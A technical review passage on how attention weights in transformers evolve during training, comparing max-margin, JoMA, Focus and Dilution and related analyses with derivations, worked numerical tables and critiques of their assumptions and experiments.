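Training with squared error does not always leave a mixture. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies a task in which the input is a list of random vectors and the query is a copy of one of them. The model must output the vector that immediately followed the original. The model's first layer is frozen and only links each vector to the one before it. The value matrix is also fixed, so training changes only the second layer's merged query-key matrix.

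In principle, a model can reach zero squared error without selecting any token. If the tokens are the numbers 1, 0 and −1 and the correct output is 0, equal attention to all three gives 0. With random vectors in many dimensions, such coincidences are unlikely. Gonon and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no finite matrix gives zero error on the training data. The values cannot adapt, unlike those in the regression model of Varre and colleagues, so the error can go to zero only if attention becomes one-hot.

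The paper's main theorem is that if the error goes to zero, the direction of the matrix approaches the maximum-margin solution. The smallest logit gap then grows like $\tfrac12 \ln t$, so the attention on the closest competing token falls like $1/\sqrt t$.

The theorem assumes that, during training, the error vanishes and certain interaction terms in the gradient settle down or become negligible. Logistic loss does not have these interaction terms. The researchers checked the theorem's assumptions on one representative successful run. In other settings, the cosine similarity to the maximum-margin direction generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, and they could not tell whether training was still converging or had settled on a different direction.

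### How the limit fits with the near-stop

Attention also approaches one-hot in Tian and colleagues' model, although they write in their introduction that it "will not collapse to one-hot". The accumulated push $B_n$ in their Theorem 4 has no upper bound, so neither does the leading distinct token's advantage over the rarer ones.

The two statements apply to different lengths of training. For "river" to get ten times as much attention as "rain", its growth factor has to reach 127. In the earlier example with ten next tokens and both learning rates at 0.5, the upper limit on the growth factor reaches 127 only when the correct next token has a lead of about 900. That would take about $10^{389}$ steps, so any feasible training run ends in a stable mixture.

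The models differ greatly in how fast they approach their limits. In the table, $t$ is training time under gradient flow or ordinary gradient descent.

| Analysis | What training changes | Loss | Attention on the other tokens, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarzanagh and colleagues | Attention only | Logistic and similar | Falls like $1/t$ |
| Gonon and colleagues | Attention only | Squared error | Falls like $1/\sqrt t$ |
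| Varre and colleagues | Attention and values | Logistic | Falls like $1/(\ln t)^2$ |
| Varre and colleagues | Attention and values | Squared error | Stays above zero |
| Tian and colleagues | Attention and output weights | Cross-entropy | Falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$ |

The first row follows from a short calculation. With fixed output weights, the gradient on the logits is proportional to the attention still on the wrong tokens, so it shrinks only as attention sharpens. If the output weights or values are trainable, the gradient also shrinks as they fit the data.

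A mixture in a trained model can therefore have several causes. The data may require it, as with "Ann" and "Bob", or the model may have fitted its targets exactly before attention could narrow further. Attention may also still be moving toward one-hot, but so slowly that the mixture would outlast any training run. These cases can't be told apart from a snapshot of the attention weights. Checking whether the logit gaps are still growing would help, but under Theorem 4 that growth soon becomes too slow to measure.

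The experiments in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* show the same difficulty. In a small synthetic test with a constant step size, the length of $q$ appeared to level off because the gradient had become tiny, although in theory it grows forever. Dividing each gradient by its length made attention one-hot sooner. The researchers also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images for 400 epochs at a constant learning rate. Its attention narrowed to fewer image patches as the attention weights grew, which fits the maximum-margin account. But *Scan and Snap* also predicts narrower attention in its scanning phase, so we can't tell from this experiment whether attention would end up one-hot or remain a mixture.

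## How a nonlinear layer makes attention narrow and then widen

*Scan and Snap* leaves out the nonlinear layer (MLP) that normally follows attention. In *JoMA*, Tian and colleagues added this layer and the residual connection from the query token. Their equations predict that attention first narrows, as in *Scan and Snap*, and then widens as less prominent tokens gain attention. Part of this result is exact, but the widening depends on several approximations.

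### The model with an MLP

The MLP has $K$ hidden nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function $\phi$, such as ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given query token, the output of node $k$ is

$$h_k = \phi\Big(\sum_l v_{kl}\, b_l + \xi_k\Big),$$

where $b_l$ is the attention on contextual token $l$, $v_{kl}$ is the node's weight for that token, and $\xi_k$ is its weight for the query token. The last term comes from the residual connection and acts as a threshold. If it is negative, the node switches on only when the context provides enough evidence.

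*JoMA* analyzes the attention logits and the weights into the hidden nodes. It represents everything above them by a signal $g_k$, the rate at which the loss would fall if $h_k$ grew, and assumes that averages involving this signal stay constant during training. This is a strong assumption for a one-layer model, where the signal contains the prediction error, which shrinks as the model learns. *JoMA* therefore leaves out the shrinking error, which is one of the two reasons attention nearly stops changing in *Scan and Snap*.

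### A token's logit follows from its MLP weights

The exact result holds for exponential attention, a simplified form that leaves out the softmax's normalisation. Token $l$ gets the weight $b_l = x_l e^{z_l}/A$, where $x_l$ is its frequency in the sequence, $z_l$ is its attention logit and $A$ is a constant. Because $A$ is constant, raising one token's logit doesn't reduce the weights of the others.

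Gradient flow changes the weights and the logits as follows, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training sequences and $\phi'_k$ for the slope of $\phi$ at node $k$:

$$\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[g_k \phi'_k b_l], \qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt} = \sum_k v_{kl}\, \mathbb{E}[g_k \phi'_k b_l].$$

The same average appears in both equations. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\frac{dz_l}{dt} = \sum_k v_{kl}\, \frac{dv_{kl}}{dt} = \frac{d}{dt}\Big(\frac12 \sum_k v_{kl}^2\Big),$$

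and if everything starts at zero, then at all times

$$z_l = \frac12 \sum_k v_{kl}^2.$$

A token's attention logit is therefore half the sum of its squared MLP weights, so the weights alone determine attention. The relation also reproduces the early lag of attention, because squaring a small weight gives a much smaller logit.

This derivation works for any $\phi$, even without the constant-signal assumption. It assumes orthogonal embeddings, logits trained directly as table entries, equal learning rates for the logits and the MLP weights, and training sequences that all end in the same query token. If the learning rates differ, the right-hand side gains a factor $\eta_Z/\eta_V$, where $\eta_V$ is the learning rate of the MLP weights. The sequences must end in the same query token because query tokens share the MLP weights, so training on sequences that end in "boat" would change $v_{kl}$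 without changing the logits for "bank".

Conservation laws are relations that hold throughout gradient flow. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) described all such laws for a single attention layer and showed that adding a residual connection around a block does not change its laws.

### What softmax requires

With softmax attention, the gradient has the extra term from the competition between tokens. To integrate it, Tian and colleagues assume that a token's attention is uncorrelated with the training signal that reaches the attention layer, and that the average attention $\bar b_l$ on each token stays constant over time. The relation then becomes

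$$z_l = \frac12 \sum_k \Big( v_{kl}^2 - \bar b_l \sum_j v_{kj}^2 \Big).$$

The subtracted part makes the logits sum to zero, as in *Scan and Snap*. The second assumption is awkward in a theory of how attention changes, because it can hold only approximately, and only while attention changes little.

Tian and colleagues tested the formula by training models with softmax attention and a linear MLP on two synthetic datasets. The predicted logits correlated strongly with the real ones, but neither of the formula's two parts did so alone. This supports the formula as an approximation in the linear case. The results below use exponential attention instead, which doesn't require this approximation.

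### With a linear layer, one token wins

Suppose first that $\phi$ is linear, so its slope is always 1, and that there is one hidden node. Under the constant-signal assumption, each token has a fixed signal strength $\Delta_l = \mathbb{E}[g\, x_l]$. Inserting the relation for the logit and absorbing $A$ into the time scale gives

$$\frac{dv_l}{dt} = \Delta_l\, e^{v_l^2/2}.$$

A larger weight brings more attention, which makes the weight grow faster. Moving the exponential to the left and integrating from zero gives

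$$\int_0^{v_l} e^{-u^2/2}\, du = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; \mathrm{erf}\!\Big(\frac{v_l}{\sqrt2}\Big) = \Delta_l\, t,$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from zero to infinity. The ratio $\mathrm{erf}(v_l/\sqrt2)/\Delta_l$ is therefore the same for all tokens at any moment. The paper prints $\mathrm{erf}(v_l/2)$ in its Theorem 2, which must be a slip, because that expression would belong to an equation with $e^{v^2/4}$. The same integral appears with the correct $\sqrt2$ later in its appendix.

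The error function cannot exceed 1. The token with the strongest signal reaches that limit first, at time $1.25/\Delta_l$, when its weight becomes infinite. A token with half that signal has reached only $\mathrm{erf}(v/\sqrt2) = 0.5$ by then, so its weight stops at 0.67. For a token with 90% of the strongest signal, the weight stops at 1.64. (The misprinted formula would give 0.95 and 2.33.) Weights of 0.67 and 1.64 correspond to finite logits of 0.23 and 1.35, so all attention ends up on the token with the strongest signal.

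The ranking and the outcome agree with *Scan and Snap*, but the numbers differ. The logit of "rain", which is three quarters as frequent as "river", can rise to at most 0.66 here, compared with 0.41 in *Scan and Snap*.

In the equation, weights can become infinite in finite time because the training signal never fades and nothing normalises the attention. This wouldn't happen in a real model. Still, when Tian and colleagues trained a linear MLP with softmax attention, some of a node's weights kept growing while the others levelled off after an initial rise, as the theory predicts. They note that the result extends to softmax if the normalisation is the same for all sequences and average attention is even across tokens. Even attention is a reasonable approximation early in training, but not once one token receives much more attention than the others.

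### A score in place of the distinct/common split

The signal strength $\Delta_l$ replaces the division into distinct and common tokens. It is a product:

$$\Delta_l = \mathbb{E}[g \mid l] \times P(l),$$

where both factors refer to sequences with the given query token. The first is the average training signal when token $l$ is present, which measures how well the token discriminates between next tokens. The second is the token's frequency.

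In the "bank" example, "flooded" and "lent" each have probability 0.5 at the start of training. The signal at the node that predicts "flooded" is then $+0.5$ in sequences where "flooded" comes next and $-0.5$ in the others.

| Contextual token | Probability with "flooded" | Probability with "lent" | Discriminativeness | Frequency | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
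| mud | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| loan | 0 | 0.4 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The earlier borderline case, a token that occurs 999 times with "flooded" and once with "lent", has a discriminativeness of 0.499, so it behaves almost exactly like a distinct token here. A token with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05 has a signal strength of 0.05, the same as "mud".

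The last row of the table shows another difference. "Loan" gets a negative weight, but the attention logit depends on the square of the weight, so "loan" attracts as much attention as "river". Evidence against a next token is as useful to the node as evidence for it. With exponential attention, logits also never become negative, so the logit for "the" stays at zero while others rise.

### With a nonlinear layer, every token has a target

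With ReLU, a node receives no gradient from inputs that leave it inactive. The node's weights determine which inputs these are, so $\Delta_l$ now changes during training. The updates from inputs that should activate the node and from inputs that should not can then cancel, and the weights settle at finite values.

Tian and colleagues analysed this for two groups of inputs, each scattered evenly in all directions around its own centre, one of which is zero. Their Theorem 3 assumes that attention stays even and applies only near a balance point $\mu$. There, the weights move toward $\mu$ at a speed roughly proportional to the remaining distance. The balance point lies in the direction of the nonzero centre, so a contextual token that is frequent in that group has a large target value.

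Whether a balance point exists depends on how the inputs are distributed. The appendix, which labels this part of the analysis "tentative", shows that one exists if a certain quantity computed from the distribution is at least 0.25. For the normal distribution, it is only 0.16, and two normally distributed groups of equal width have no balance point at all. At a balance point, the inputs that switch the node on must exceed its threshold by the same average amount in both groups. With these normal distributions, the average is always larger for the group whose centre is higher relative to the threshold, and the node can tell the groups apart only if their centres differ in this way. The theorem therefore requires data with more extreme values than a normal distribution produces.

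The next step is not a proof. Tian and colleagues simplify the equation near the balance point and multiply it by the attention factor from the conserved relation:

$$\frac{dv_j}{dt} = (\mu_j - v_j)\, e^{v_j^2/2}.$$

This treats the target as fixed. In the full model, a change in attention also changes the node's inputs, which could move the target.

### Large targets first, small ones later

Let $\delta_j = 1 - v_j/\mu_j$ be the share of the way that weight $j$ still has to go. The equation gives $d\delta_j/dt = -\delta_j\, e^{v_j^2/2}$. At the start, when all weights are zero, every gap shrinks at the same relative rate. But a weight with a large target covers more distance in that time, which brings its token more attention and speeds it up. Near the end, its gap closes at the rate $e^{\mu_j^2/2}$. Theorem 4 of *JoMA* accordingly says that, late in training,

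$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta_j)}{\ln(1/\delta_k)} \approx \frac{e^{\mu_j^2/2}}{e^{\mu_k^2/2}}.$$

The table shows the equation's results for two equally frequent tokens with targets of 3 and 2.5. The attention weights are normalised to sum to one.

| Time | Weight of the first token (target 3) | Weight of the second token (target 2.5) | Attention on the second token | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
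| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.18 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 2.36 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.67 | 2.98 | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

At time 0.67, the first token has nearly reached its target and holds 95% of the attention, which looks like the start of one-hot attention. But the first token's logit can't rise much further, while the second token's weight still has a third of the distance to its target left to cover. Attention on the second token then climbs back to 20% and stays there. Finite targets for every weight can therefore also produce a permanent mixture.

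The size of the drop depends heavily on the length of the target vector. If $\mu$ has length one, no component exceeds 1, so the speed ratio in Theorem 4 is at most $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$. No logit exceeds ½, so a token can get at most 1.65 times as much attention as an equally frequent one. If the targets in the example were scaled down to unit length with their proportions unchanged, the second token would get about 48% of the attention and the drop would practically disappear. Theorem 4 holds for targets of any length, so it doesn't guarantee that attention becomes sparse. The paper's plot of falling and rising entropy uses $v^2$ to compute attention, but the conserved relation requires $v^2/2$. This doubles the logits and exaggerates how far attention narrows.

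Theorem 4 is also weaker than it looks. If the slower weight has a target of 2.5, the theorem's error bound guarantees the ratio to within 10% only once that weight is within $e^{-1000}$ of its target. The qualitative order does not depend on this bound, since one can solve the simplified equation numerically, as in the table.

### Training runs on WikiText

Tian and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on WikiText-2 and the larger WikiText-103. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, attention entropy in the one-layer models fell and then rose, much like the theoretical curve. In deeper models, entropy followed a similar curve in the top layers but not in the lower ones. The researchers attribute this difference to interactions between layers.

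At high learning rates, attention became extremely sparse, as in *Scan and Snap*. The runs in which it narrowed and then widened had the lowest validation loss. This doesn't show that widening improves the model, because the learning rate affects validation loss in many other ways. For a one-layer model, Tian and colleagues suggest that the slow growth of the smaller weights may only prolong training, "with no clear benefits".

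The entropy curves are also indirect evidence for the mechanism, because the theory concerns individual weights and their targets, while the experiment measures an average over many tokens. *Focus and Dilution* reports that attention grows and then dilutes in a model with trained embeddings and no MLP, so a nonlinear layer isn't the only possible cause. In pretrained OPT and Pythia models, the fall and rise in attention entropy were less clear.

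*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) gives some independent support for the order in which tokens gain attention. Transformers trained on a task that required several sparse attention patterns learned them one at a time, starting with the statistically most important. The paper attributes these stages to attention heads first competing and later cooperating, which *JoMA* does not model.

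### How deeper models might learn a hierarchy

The late growth of the smaller weights matters more in a model with several layers. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with data from a tree of hidden yes-or-no variables. A class label is at the top, and each variable below it copies its parent with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and takes the opposite value otherwise. The variables at the bottom determine which tokens appear in the sequence.

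Two tokens are closely related if they share an ancestor only a few levels up. Let $H$ be the number of levels up to their nearest common ancestor and $L$ the depth of the tree. Theorem 5 gives the probability that one token appears when the other does:

$$P(l \mid m) = 1 - \frac{1-\rho^{2H}}{2\,(1-r)}, \qquad r = \rho_0\,\rho^{L-1},$$

where $\rho_0$ describes how the class label affects the variables just below it. If $\rho$ and $\rho_0$ are both close to 1, this is approximately $1 - H/L$.

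With $\rho = \rho_0 = 0.99$ and a depth of 4, each token appears in about 2% of sequences. If one token is present, another with the same parent appears with probability 0.75. The probability is 0.50 if their nearest common ancestor is two levels up and 0.26 if it is three levels up.

This formula is exact, but the account of learning built on it is qualitative. Tokens that co-occur often with the query token should have large targets, so attention groups tokens with the same parent first. Hidden nodes of the MLP then come to represent the parent variables. The next layer can use these nodes as its tokens, and it groups neighbouring parents because they also co-occur often. Direct links between distant tokens form too slowly to interfere. If a query token has no close relatives, the late widening is useful because it eventually lets attention reach more distant ones.

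In this account, hidden nodes learn to represent the hidden variables. Tian and colleagues tested this by training three-layer transformers on data from three-level trees, with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and sequences of 30. For each hidden variable, they found the node in the corresponding layer whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the lowest layer, these correlations averaged between 0.94 and 1.00, depending on the tree. One layer up, the averages were lower, for example 0.81 for one of the trees with 20 classes and 0.55 for one with 50.

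The result for the lowest layer is strong, but the values for the layer above are harder to interpret, because picking the best of thousands of nodes raises the correlation even if none of them represents the variable. The test was also run only on the trained model, so it can't show that nearby tokens were grouped first.

Several later studies used data from similar trees:

- *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) matched the number of transformer layers to the number of levels in the tree. The attention maps of the trained models were compatible with belief propagation, an exact method for inferring hidden variables in a tree, carried out across successive layers.
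- In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), trained networks represented deeper levels of the tree as the training set grew. The measurements of these representations used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs step by step.
- *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) considered how much data a network should need if it uses the hidden variables it has already found to infer deeper ones. Convolutional networks improved with more data at a rate compatible with this strategy, but transformers followed a different law.

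The last result is a problem for the *JoMA* account, in which each layer builds on the variables found by the layer below. But this result concerns the amount of data, not the course of a single training run, so it does not directly contradict the predicted order.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives a rigorous proof of learning level by level, under more controlled training. It trains the levels of a network one after another, starting with the one closest to the input, and uses new samples at each stage. While one level trains, it is connected directly to the label and all later levels are ignored, because untrained levels would obscure the signal. *JoMA* trains all layers together and relies on the constant-signal assumption instead of this separation.

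Transformers also don't always learn a hierarchy in stages. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), they learned dense grammars level by level but sparse ones in a single step. Preliminary evidence suggested that one attention layer is enough for very sparse grammars. The paper's theoretical argument covers only the first stage of learning and leaves open how the hidden variables themselves are learned.

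## What changes when the token embeddings are trained too

Most of the analyses so far keep the token embeddings fixed. Real models train them, and each embedding affects many attention logits at once. In *Focus and Dilution*, the embeddings, the query and key matrices and the output weights train together from very small starting values. Attention to the most frequent token first rises and then partly falls, and the cycle repeats for rarer tokens. The initial rise seems to contradict *Scan and Snap*, where common tokens lose attention.

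### Data from a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the one before it. Here, the next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise drawn at random with fixed probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$, which are also the tokens' long-run shares of the sequence. The proofs assume one frequent token and several equally rare ones.

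The model has an embedding table $U$, query and key matrices, and an output matrix $W_O$ that turns the token composition into scores. It has no MLP, no positions and no residual connection, but the query token can attend to itself. The two tables from the start of this report become

$$Z = U W_Q W_K^\top U^\top, \qquad Y = U W_O.$$

If three tokens have frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 0.8$, the frequent token follows itself with probability 0.96. After a rare token, the next token is the same one with probability 0.82, the frequent token with probability 0.16 and the other rare token with probability 0.02.

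The theory again assumes infinitely long sequences, so every context has the same token frequencies and the current token can affect the prediction only through attention. While attention is spread evenly, the model can do no better than predict the overall frequencies every time.

### Saddle points

A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, like a mountain pass. The parameters barely move near it, so the loss curve looks flat. A small deviation $\varepsilon$ in a downhill direction grows like $\varepsilon e^{\mu t}$, where $\mu$ is the growth rate, so leaving takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\mu$. In saddle-to-saddle learning, training passes from one saddle point to the next, and the model learns something new in between.

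The table shows the flat stretches for the three-token example.

| Point in training | Prediction after the frequent token | Prediction after a rare token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ⅓ for each token | ⅓ for each token | 1.10 |
| After stage 1 | 0.80 frequent, 0.10 each rare | The same | 0.64 |
| After stage 3 | 0.96 frequent, 0.02 each rare | 0.16 frequent, 0.42 each rare | 0.36 |
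| Best possible | 0.96 frequent, 0.02 each rare | 0.16 frequent, 0.82 itself, 0.02 other rare | 0.26 |

### Stage 1: the embeddings line up

With all weights near zero, the model gives every token probability $1/M$. Its average error is therefore $\pi - \tfrac1M\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. Gradient flow near this point is approximately

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = G\,W_O^\top, \qquad \frac{dW_O}{dt} = U^\top G, \qquad G = \pi\,\big(\pi - \tfrac1M \mathbf 1\big)^\top.$$

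The embeddings and output weights make each other grow. Because $G$ has rank one, only one pattern can grow, and everything else stays near its starting size. The result is

$$U \propto \pi\,\alpha^\top, \qquad W_O \propto \alpha\,\big(\pi - \tfrac1M \mathbf 1\big)^\top.$$

All embeddings now point along a single direction $\alpha$, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. In the example, the frequent token's embedding is eight times as long as the others. The direction $\alpha$ depends on the random starting weights.

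Researchers call this alignment "condensation". According to *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), one explanation is that all neurons in a layer follow the same equation, so if that equation has only a few stable points, many neurons end up at the same ones.

Attention barely changes because the update to $W_Q$ contains $W_K$, two factors of $U$ and the table $Y$, which is itself a product of two small matrices. If all weights have size $\varepsilon$, this update is of order $\varepsilon^5$, while the update to the embeddings is of order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-2}$. The lag is therefore much greater than in the model with two tables.

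Growth stops at the second saddle point, when the predictions match the overall frequencies. For an exact match, the differences between scores must equal the differences between the logarithms of the frequencies, but after condensation the scores are linear in the frequencies. If there are only two distinct frequencies, some overall scale satisfies both conditions, but if there are more, generally none does.

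### Stage 2: attention turns to the most frequent token

At the second saddle point, the gradients of $U$ and $W_O$ are zero, and only the query and key matrices have a direction in which they can grow:

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^\top W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^\top W_Q.$$

The rate $c$ is positive and proportional to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were zero, the current token would not help predict the next one, and attention would have nothing to learn.

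Both matrices grow exponentially and align with $\alpha$. If $w_i$ is the length of token $i$'s embedding along $\alpha$, the attention logits become

$$Z_{ij} = a\, w_i\, w_j,$$

where $a$ is the growing strength of attention. Every query token now ranks the contextual tokens by overall frequency. In the example, the embedding lengths at the saddle point are 1.42 and 0.18. If they stay fixed while $a$ rises from 0 to 1, the frequent token's attention to its own copies rises from 0.80 to 0.96. A rare token's attention to the frequent token rises from 0.80 to only 0.83.

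For the rare query tokens, this is a change for the worse. After a rare token, the model already gives the frequent token a probability of 0.80 when the correct value is 0.16, and attending to it more pushes that probability higher still. The gradient for a single entry of $Z$ shows the conflict. At the saddle point, the downhill direction for $Z_{ij}$ is proportional to

$$\pi_i(\pi_i - s)\;\pi_j(\pi_j - s), \qquad s = \sum_l \pi_l^2,$$

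which is negative when the query token is rare and the contextual token is frequent. If the entries could change independently, as in *Scan and Snap*, rare query tokens would turn away from the frequent token immediately. They can't, because all embeddings lie along one line and the logits rise together. The frequent token, acting as query, contributes eight times as much to the growth of $a$ as the two rare tokens together take away.

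### The same first steps on other data

The first stage builds on *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025), which studies a one-layer transformer with an MLP and fixed input vectors. The model classifies inputs into two classes, and the analysis doesn't depend on a particular dataset. The value matrix condenses toward the difference between the summed token vectors of the two classes, while the query and key matrices hardly change.

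Their model multiplies three small matrices together instead of two. Training therefore takes much longer to escape the starting point, with a time of order $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the escape take about ten times as long, compared with 1.5 times as long in the Markov model.

Chen and Luo then assume that the other weights have nearly settled while the query and key matrices are still small. Under this assumption, both matrices approach rank one, which they call rank collapse. They saw the same order of events in a two-layer transformer trained on WikiText, with residual connections but no layer normalisation. Their theory ends with this collapse, but the Markov model shows which tokens the collapsed attention gives the most weight to and what happens next.

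### Stage 3: the embeddings weaken the preference

Once attention has grown, it also affects the embeddings. Let $w$ be the list of embedding lengths and $o$ the corresponding list for the output weights, so that $U = w\alpha^\top$ and $W_O = \alpha o^\top$. Then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,o \;-\; a\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}^{\!\top}\right) w.$$

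The second term was negligible while $a$ was close to zero. It now pulls the embedding lengths away from the token frequencies. With $w_1$ for the frequent token and $w_r$ for each rare one, the paper proves that the difference

$$(1-\pi_1)\,w_1 - (M-1)\,\pi_1\,w_r$$

starts at zero and grows exponentially near the second saddle point.

The paper concludes that $w_1$ and $w_r$ must move in opposite directions. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because both could grow if $w_1$ grew sufficiently faster than $w_r$. In the experiments, however, the rare tokens' embeddings did shrink.

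As $w_r$ shrinks, the logit $a\,w_r w_1$ that makes rare query tokens attend to the frequent one shrinks too. If $w_r$ becomes negative, that logit also becomes negative, while the logit between two rare tokens, $a\,w_r^2$, is positive. The frequent token then attends almost only to itself, and the rare tokens attend to each other and themselves, so the name "dilution" fits only the rare query tokens.

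The appendix constructs a critical point with this pattern, where the model makes the predictions in the third row of the table. The proof does not show that training reaches this point from the second saddle point.

### Stage 4: a new direction opens

The model still can't distinguish the rare tokens. They share the same embedding and attention pattern, so their errors cancel and the gradients of both tables are zero. If the frequencies are exactly equal, small deviations from the line along $\alpha$ don't grow exponentially either, so training could stay here for a very long time.

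A small difference in frequency changes this. Suppose one of two rare tokens becomes more frequent by $\delta$ and the other less frequent by the same amount. The gradient of $Y$ is then of order $\delta$. The parts of the embeddings and output weights perpendicular to $\alpha$, written $U_\perp$ and $W_{O\perp}$, follow the same kind of equation as in stage 1:

$$\frac{dU_\perp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W_{O\perp}^\top, \qquad \frac{dW_{O\perp}}{dt} = -U_\perp^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}.$$

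They grow at a rate proportional to $\delta$, whereas any instability along the old line grows at a rate of at most order $\delta^2$. The embeddings therefore leave the line, and the model can start to separate the rare tokens. Halving the frequency difference roughly doubles the time before this happens.

The proof covers a vocabulary of three tokens. The paper suggests that once the model has learned the most frequent token, the remaining tokens form a smaller problem of the same kind. The whole cycle would then restart, but this is a hypothesis.

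### Experiments on artificial and natural text

The synthetic experiment used four tokens with frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, but the appendix describes frequencies that halve from one token to the next, which would give 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. The training set had 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens, and the embeddings had 256 dimensions.

The embeddings and output weights quickly condensed while the query and key matrices kept their random structure. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most frequent token rose for all query tokens together. Afterwards, that token's attention concentrated on itself. The other tokens attended to it less, and their embeddings shrank before growing in a new direction. The pattern then repeated with the second most frequent token.

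These runs differ from the theory in two ways that could have mattered:

- The optimiser was Adam, whose steps depend little on gradient size, so the $\varepsilon^5$ argument doesn't explain why attention stayed still.
- The sequences were short. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the current token and its repeats fill about a quarter of a 20-token sequence even if its overall frequency is 0.01. Even attention can therefore already pick up some of the repetition.

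The researchers also trained the same simplified architecture on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They tracked the three most frequent tokens and three randomly chosen tokens of medium frequency. In one WikiText example, the query token was "continue" and the context contained "the", a comma, whitespace and two other tokens. Attention was spread out at first, moved to the whitespace, spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. The whitespace embedding kept growing while others shrank for a time. Results on TinyStories were similar. On natural text, even the most frequent tokens' embeddings occasionally shrank.

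This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a handful of tokens in a model without the usual transformer components. The final focus on the query token may result from the missing residual connection, since without one the model can use the current token only through attention.

### Two meanings of frequency

In *Scan and Snap*, a contextual token attracts attention based on how frequently it occurs with a given next token, and the output weights are already informative. In *Focus and Dilution*, frequency means a token's share of the whole dataset, and all weights start near zero, so none are informative at first.

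The two sets of theorems apply to different data. Tian and colleagues require the overlap between classes to be small, whereas in infinitely long Markov sequences every next token comes with the same mixture of contextual tokens, so the classes overlap completely.

The gradient at zero shows when overall frequency matters. The initial push on the output score of contextual token $l$ for next token $n$ has the same form as the signal strength in *JoMA*:

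$$P(l)\,\Big(P(n \mid l) - \tfrac1M\Big),$$

where $P(l)$ is the token's overall frequency and $M$ is the number of candidates. In the "bank" example, it is zero for "the" because "flooded" and "lent" are equally likely. If "flooded" came next 80% of the time, "the" would get a push of $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ toward "flooded", although it still wouldn't help tell the two apart. Small starting weights thus favour common tokens only when some next tokens are more frequent than others, as they are in natural text.

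Training the embeddings is not enough on its own to produce the effect. In the sentiment model of Wu and colleagues, the first training step shifts each token's embedding along the output vector in proportion to how many more times the token occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. A token that occurs 30 times, all in positive texts, therefore shifts more than one that occurs 500 times in each, which has no systematic shift.

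In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) found a similar starting point in other tasks. When the weights start small, a token's embedding first reflects $P(n \mid l)$, the distribution of labels or next tokens in sequences that contain it. The embedding reflects statistics involving other context tokens later, because these enter the gradient multiplied by more factors of the small embeddings. When a model learned addition, for example, the number embeddings first formed an ordered line and later separated into odd and even. A training run of a real language model also fitted this progression.

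Frequency also affects the order of learning in language models. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), the embeddings of the 100 most frequent words settled clearly sooner than those of the next 100. But the most frequent words also tend to have grammatical functions, and the study could not separate the two effects. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) likewise found that models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, but neither result shows which tokens the models attend to.

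The two accounts predict different changes in the attention logit between a query token such as "bank" and a frequent but uninformative token such as "the". *Scan and Snap* predicts that the logit falls from the start, while *Focus and Dilution* predicts that it rises and then falls. The attention weight is a less reliable test than the logit, because a frequent token gets a large share of attention even when all the logits are equal. Attention entropy isn't decisive either, because *JoMA*, like *Focus and Dilution*, predicts that attention narrows and then widens.

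To test whether condensation causes the early rise, one could train the model twice, starting once with all weights very small and once with embeddings and output weights from a trained model. If condensation is the cause, the rise should disappear in the second run, because the embeddings would no longer lie along one line. In the WikiText example, attention moves to whitespace when training starts from small weights, but the paper doesn't include the second run.

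## What the learned weights record about tokens

When all weights start small, one can calculate the first gradient steps by hand. *Focus and Dilution* did this for a Markov chain, and *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did it for ordinary text and a model with several layers, residual connections and positions. According to their theorem, a formula built from three tables of corpus statistics approximates each weight matrix early in training.

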